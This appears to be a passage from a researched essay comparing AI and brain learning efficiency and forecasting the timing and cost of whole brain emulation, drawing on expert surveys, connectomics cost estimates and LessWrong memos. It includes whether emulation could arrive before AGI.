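*E*, *A* and *B* are constants. When developers split their computing power between size and data in the best way, the *N* term is 0.28 ÷ 0.34, or about 0.82, times as large as the *D* term. In an infinitely large model, the *N* term would vanish. The *D* term could then become 1.82 times larger without increasing the error, so the model could manage with

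**1.82^(1 ÷ 0.28) ≈ 8.5 times less data**

This is much smaller than a 50,000-fold gap. But the formula describes networks trained in the usual way, and other methods may follow a different curve. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes training extremely large networks at very high learning rates on small, varied data sets. In 2024 a program called EfficientZero V2 outscored the human benchmark on a typical Atari game after the equivalent of two hours of play. It learned a model of each game and used that model to plan, but still did badly on games that require long exploration. Engineers may therefore be able to close much of the gap without learning anything new about the brain.

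### Energy and bodies

A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses roughly 3,200 kilowatt-hours in its first 18 years. A data centre that draws one gigawatt uses that much in about 11 seconds. However, a model is trained once, and many people can then use it. If training took a gigawatt for 100 days and a billion people used the model, each person's share would be 2.4 kilowatt-hours, which a brain uses in five days. Running the model would take additional energy.

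One of Byrnes's readers thought that machines would eventually need chips with spiking neurons to become affordable and competitive. Byrnes replied that a computer could use about 10,000 times as much energy as a brain before its electricity cost more than his local minimum wage. The brain's efficiency matters for building a human-level robot with a brain-sized computer, but much less for running software in a data centre.

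AI is still clearly weak at controlling a body. According to Patel, a person can learn to operate almost any humanoid robot or robot arm by remote control within hours, but AI that has learned from millions of hours of demonstrations can't carry out complex, open-ended tasks with the same machines. The robots can do useful work when a person operates them, so the main obstacle is control.

Large amounts of data can sometimes make up for slow learning, as in driving. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand times as much data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience. But Waymo's cars have driven roughly 200 million miles on public roads without a human driver.

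### What sets the date for abilities?

If reproducing an ability requires no more knowledge of the brain than people already have, the forecasting formula gives a waiting time of zero for neuroscience. This seems to be true of programming and much other office work. When machines can do that work then depends on computing power, training data and better methods, regardless of whether knowledge of the brain doubles every year or every 20 years.

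Byrnes uses this difference to explain why he expects AGI within decades while many neuroscientists expect to need centuries. They want to know every calculation the brain performs and how its cells carry it out, and he agrees that this could take centuries.

Neuroscience could still affect when brain function is reproduced if efficient learning depends on a rule that evolved in brains and that engineers haven't discovered. But the date would then depend on when someone discovers that rule, and the number of recorded neurons doesn't predict that. Patel expects AI companies to try to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers look for the answer.

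The growth of neuroscience is most likely to determine when people can build a machine with human instincts and motives as well as human abilities. Byrnes thinks people can build AGI without understanding human social instincts, though understanding them would help make AGI safe. He expects those instincts to be harder to understand than the neocortex.

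## When do researchers now expect a copied brain, and could AI bring it sooner?

Researchers who study brain emulation hope for the first copied human brain by the late 2040s, while the typical neuroscientist in a 2024 survey expected one around 2125. AI has recently cut the cost of correcting wiring maps by a large amount, so a copy may come before either date. But a copy also requires measurements of living brains, and AI has done much less to speed those up.

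### Estimates from inside the field

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the survey of the field by Zanichelli's team, forecasts that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as fruit flies, bees and small fish, "could arrive within the decade". A project to emulate one would probably cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Schons, who led the team's project, gives a range of three to eight years, based on dozens of conversations with experts and his own guesses from technology trends.

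If that first step succeeds, Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. Costs could easily be ten times higher. He also allows another ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human, which would put a human emulation between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

The Allen Institute wrote in May 2026 that human brain emulation is "likely a few decades away", and gave the same three to eight years for the fly and the larval zebrafish. This estimate is not really independent, because Anton Arkhipov of the institute is one of Zanichelli's co-authors on *State of Brain Emulation 2025*. Some of the report's team also stand to gain if the field grows. According to the report's website, Philip Shiu owns shares in Eon Systems, and Schons owns the company that coordinated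 the project. The team knows the methods better than almost anyone, but people who thought emulation was hopeless would probably not have joined it.

### What 312 neuroscientists expected

In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) put the question to a much broader group. Between August and October 2024, they emailed about 270 researchers who study engrams, the physical traces of memories, and about 3,800 people who had presented work at a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. They offered $75 or $20 for completing the survey. Of the 312 people who responded, 230 finished it.

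They asked by which year someone would have emulated at least one worm, one mouse and one human. Participants gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 per cent confident. The medians were:

| Animal | 10 per cent confident | 50 per cent confident | 90 per cent confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

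The date for a human brain is approximate because participants chose from a list on which 2095 was followed by 2125, 2150, 2200 and "never". An answer of 2125 could therefore mean any year from about 2110 to 2137. Only about one in ten participants put the chance of anyone ever emulating a human brain below 10 per cent.

The dates also don't fit steady exponential growth. A mouse has about 230,000 times as many neurons as the worm, or nearly 18 doublings, and the median dates for the two are 20 years apart. Going from mouse to human takes only about ten more doublings, but those median dates are 60 years apart. Participants apparently expected methods from the first emulation to carry over to a mouse, and a human brain to bring difficulties that a neuron count doesn't measure.

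The survey participants were more cautious than Schons even about the smallest brains. He thinks a fly emulation could arrive by about 2034, whereas they gave 2045 for a worm. The estimates for humans differ partly because of the definition used. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked about a copy whose behaviour nobody could distinguish from that of the particular brain it came from, while Schons has in mind a generic human brain.

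Only 12 per cent of the engram researchers and 7 per cent of the conference group responded, so the results may be biased. But the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for emulation had no special reason to reply. Most participants were also estimating something outside their own work, and their knowledge of memory didn't bring them much closer to agreement. About 70 per cent thought that long-term memories consist mainly of connections and their strengths, but they disagreed about which physical details someone would have to read to recover a memory.

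That disagreement affects whether a date is possible at all. Participants considered an animal's brain that researchers had preserved perfectly, with chemicals and then cold. They gave a median probability of 40 per cent that someone could in theory build an emulation with that animal's memories, using activity recordings only from other members of its species. The median rose to 62 per cent if researchers had also recorded the animal's own brain cells before it died. So neuroscientists think recordings from the living brain matter a good deal, and these are the hardest data to get from a person.

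### Pricing a wiring map of the mouse

The cost of a complete wiring map is easier to estimate than the date of an emulation. In 2023 Wellcome, a British foundation that funds medical research, worked out what it would take to map all 70 million neurons of a mouse. Schons reports the main figures:

- **Imaging** would cost $200 million to $300 million and keep 20 electron microscopes running for about five years.
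- **Proofreading** by people would cost $7 billion to $21 billion.
- The whole project would take up to 17 years.

Proofreading therefore accounts for more than 95 per cent of the cost. Its estimated cost of $100 to $300 per neuron may be too low, since Schons puts the current price for rodents at about $1,000. At that price, proofreading a mouse brain would cost $70 billion.

In May 2025, Google Research released PATHFINDER, software that removes most of this work. Its neural network learned how real neurons branch and curve by training on thousands of neurons that people had already checked. For each possible join between two traced fragments, the network scores how much the result looks like a real neuron, and the program rejects implausible joins. Schons says this cuts human proofreading about 80-fold.

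**$7 billion to $21 billion ÷ 80 ≈ $90 million to $260 million**

Schons's figure for PATHFINDER's proofreading speed, 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour, allows a rough check of the reduced bill. At that speed, a mouse brain of about 440 cubic millimetres would take 6.5 million hours. If those are hours of human checking, the reduced bill works out to $13 to $40 an hour, which is a believable wage.

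PATHFINDER would cut the total cost of Wellcome's project 25- to 38-fold. The cost of mapping a neuron has historically halved about every 5.3 years, and at that rate the same reduction would have taken 25 to 28 years. Nobody has yet tested PATHFINDER on a whole mammal brain, though, and rare errors that hardly matter in a small block may matter more when software has to follow a fibre across the whole brain.

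Protein barcodes attack the same problem from the other side, by making neurons easier to tell apart. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, gets each neuron to make its own combination of marker proteins, which coloured antibodies then reveal. If there are 20 possible proteins and each neuron either has or lacks each one, there are

**2^20 ≈ 1 million combinations**

A mouse has more neurons than this, but only neurons that run close together need different barcodes. E11 hopes barcodes will make maps of whole mouse brains feasible within a few years. But a neuron has to be alive to make the proteins, so the method will be much harder to use on a human brain.

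With proofreading so much cheaper, imaging would account for more than half the cost. Even perfect software could not bring the total below $200 million, so further savings have to come from the microscopes. Schons thinks that expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER together could make a mouse map possible in about five years for $100 million, although later in the same essay he estimates that the first map would cost in the low hundreds of millions. MIT's McGovern Institute reports a longer estimate of another 10 to 15 years. The fly map took hundreds of scientists six years. A programme of the US National Institutes of Health aims to scan a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

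### Scaling the bill to a human brain

To extend Wellcome's estimate to a human, assume that imaging costs grow with the volume of the brain and proofreading costs with the number of neurons. A human brain has roughly 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's and about 1,230 times as many neurons. At the prices of 2023 this gives:

| Proofreading | Mouse map | Human map |
|---|---|---|
| By people, as Wellcome assumed | $7 billion to $21 billion | $9 trillion to $27 trillion |
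| Reduced 80-fold | $290 million to $560 million | $590 billion to $1 trillion |
| None | $200 million to $300 million | $480 billion to $720 billion |

Better tracing software therefore makes a mouse map affordable for a large research programme, but a human map remains too expensive. These figures use the same checking time for human and mouse neurons, although a human neuron may take twice as long because human neurons are more spread out. The table also includes no discount for buying thousands of microscopes, and it covers only the map, not activity recordings or building a model.

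Schons multiplies his own lower estimate for mapping a mouse brain by 1,000 and gets about $100 billion for the first map of a human brain and tens of billions for later ones. The first map alone would cost more than the tens of billions he budgets for the entire first human emulation, so his late-2040s date depends on microscopes and data storage getting much cheaper by then.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, compares ways of scanning a human brain. Electron microscopes would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost on the order of $100 billion. Expansion microscopy with ordinary light microscopes would take about 900,000 microscope-years. Much faster light microscopes already exist, and if engineers could make them sharp enough, the scan would take 16,000 microscope-years and cost perhaps $4 billion.

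Imaging one human brain could cost anywhere from $4 billion to $720 billion. If the cost keeps halving every 5.3 years, as it has historically, falling from the top of that range to the bottom would take about 40 years. Nobody has yet built a system that combines existing microscopes, but a successful one could avoid most of that wait.

### Where AI helps less

A cheaper map solves only part of the problem. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, a post announcing the work of Zanichelli's team, describes a widening gap between the size of the brains that researchers can map and their ability to record activity in them. The team considers it plausible that someone will record nearly every neuron in a small animal in the next few years, but expects recordings in mammals to cover only a limited share of neurons for the foreseeable future.

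Schons hopes AI could learn to infer what many of those recordings would show from the brain's structure, so that modellers wouldn't need them, but he calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored. Training such software requires both structural data and recordings for many of the same neurons, so researchers still have to record living brains first. The matched data set for a larval zebrafish has cost more than $10 million since 2019, though Schons expects later ones to be much cheaper.

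Faster tracing and analysis will probably move the bottleneck to later stages, such as testing and checking. If those stages take up half of a 20-year project, the project would still take at least ten years even if AI did everything else instantly.

Testing ideas in brain science often means waiting for living tissue. The memo describes the rules by which neurons change over hours and days as the most uncertain part of emulation. To learn them, researchers could grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, then preserve them and read out their molecules. Preserving a neuron kills it, so each one gives a single snapshot, and each batch takes one to three months to mature. The memo estimates that a million measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million measurements would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements copying a brain would require, because nobody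 has tried to learn the complete rules for even one type of neuron.

AI can help researchers choose the most informative experiments, so they need fewer of them, but it can't make a neuron mature on demand. Mistakes in these rules could be serious. Drugs that slightly alter brain chemistry can change mood and memory, so the memo's author suspects that a copy with slightly wrong rules would gradually become different from the original, as a person might change on long-term medication.

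For similar reasons, Schons doubts that AI will shorten his timetable much. He describes a pipeline of dozens of interdependent steps, many of which require tissue-handling skills that take years to learn. AI might speed up some steps enormously, but the slow ones would still limit the overall speed. Researchers may also find that a model needs hundreds of kinds of molecular label instead of a few.

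People and money are scarce too. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and no more than 5,000 if related work in neuroscience, hardware and software is included. They put global funding for basic neuroscience at roughly $0.5 billion a year over the past 20 years, though that figure depends heavily on what counts as basic. According to the memo, the figure has no citation, and an AI model asked to check it gave $2 billion to $4 billion as a more reasonable estimate.

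The field is so small that one donor could make a real difference. Emulating an insect's brain would cost a tiny fraction of the hundreds of billions of dollars now going into AI. But the memo's author doubts that the field could spend a sudden billion dollars well, because hiring, training and building laboratories take years.

### Could emulation arrive before superintelligent AI?

Some people concerned about the dangers of AI have hoped to upload trusted humans in time to help control it. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an earlier discussion that included Anders Sandberg, examined one such plan. According to the 2026 memo, emulation will almost certainly come too late. Its author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, but sees no prospect of a human emulation before the mid-2040s without AGI's help.

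If AGI came first, it could then bring emulation forward by decades. The memo's author supposes that AGI arrives tomorrow and makes all the software and planning essentially free. Three physical steps would remain:

| Step | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Learn how neurons respond and change | 3 to 12 months |
| Scan a mouse, run the copy and compare its behaviour | 2 to 4 months |
| Scan a human brain | 2 to 4 months |

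Each step mostly has to wait for the one before it, so together they take 7 to 20 months. The author thinks about six months is the very optimistic limit and more than a year is more realistic. The memo's opening summary allows several years, which leaves time for failed attempts and tests on monkeys. Even several years is far less than the century the survey's median implies. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues didn't ask participants what they assumed about AI, so their answers may be cautious partly because they expected human scientists to do most of the work.

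A superintelligent AI might find a faster way to scan a brain, but the memo's author doubts it. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and describing each one takes roughly 100 bits:

**170 trillion × 100 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 2 million billion bytes**

All this information is spread throughout the brain in features about 15 nanometres wide. No known method can read it from a living brain without damaging the tissue, so the author expects scanning to keep relying on slicing dead brains. This is a good argument against a quick, painless upload, but a weaker one against better slicing and imaging. The author admits not searching hard for alternatives and used the AI model Claude for many of the calculations, so the number of months is a rough guide.

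A copied brain could come before AGI if AGI took longer than forecast in the memo, or if governments stopped its development. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is close to 2046, twenty years from now, but his schedule would have to hold without the extra 20 to 50 years he allows for.

Cheap AI might also reduce the incentive to pay for a copy. The memo estimates that a human emulation would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 of the AI chips that were standard a few years ago, cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run, and think at most about five times as fast as a person. On the central estimate, the amount of thinking a person does in an hour would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a highly skilled human. Chips will get cheaper, but so will AI that does the same work. Emulations would still be useful for studying disease, and some people would want to copy themselves,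 but employers would have little reason to fund the research.

A reader who commented on the memo agreed that emulation is unlikely to reduce the risks from AI. Others worry that the research could increase those risks. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* grants that a finished human emulation would be very helpful, but argues that solving between 5 and 95 per cent of the problem would be quite bad, because AI developers could use the partial results to build more capable systems. The memo's author estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring AGI forward by about a day. Modern AI has borrowed little from recent neuroscience, so a small effect seems more likely than a large one, though one important discovery about how brains learn could prove the estimate wrong.

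In the LessWrong discussion of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, one commenter mostly agreed with the warning but made an exception for wiring maps, and was especially enthusiastic about certain mapping projects. If funders acted on that view, maps would get even further ahead of recordings, and researchers would have to wait for the recordings to catch up before they could copy a brain.
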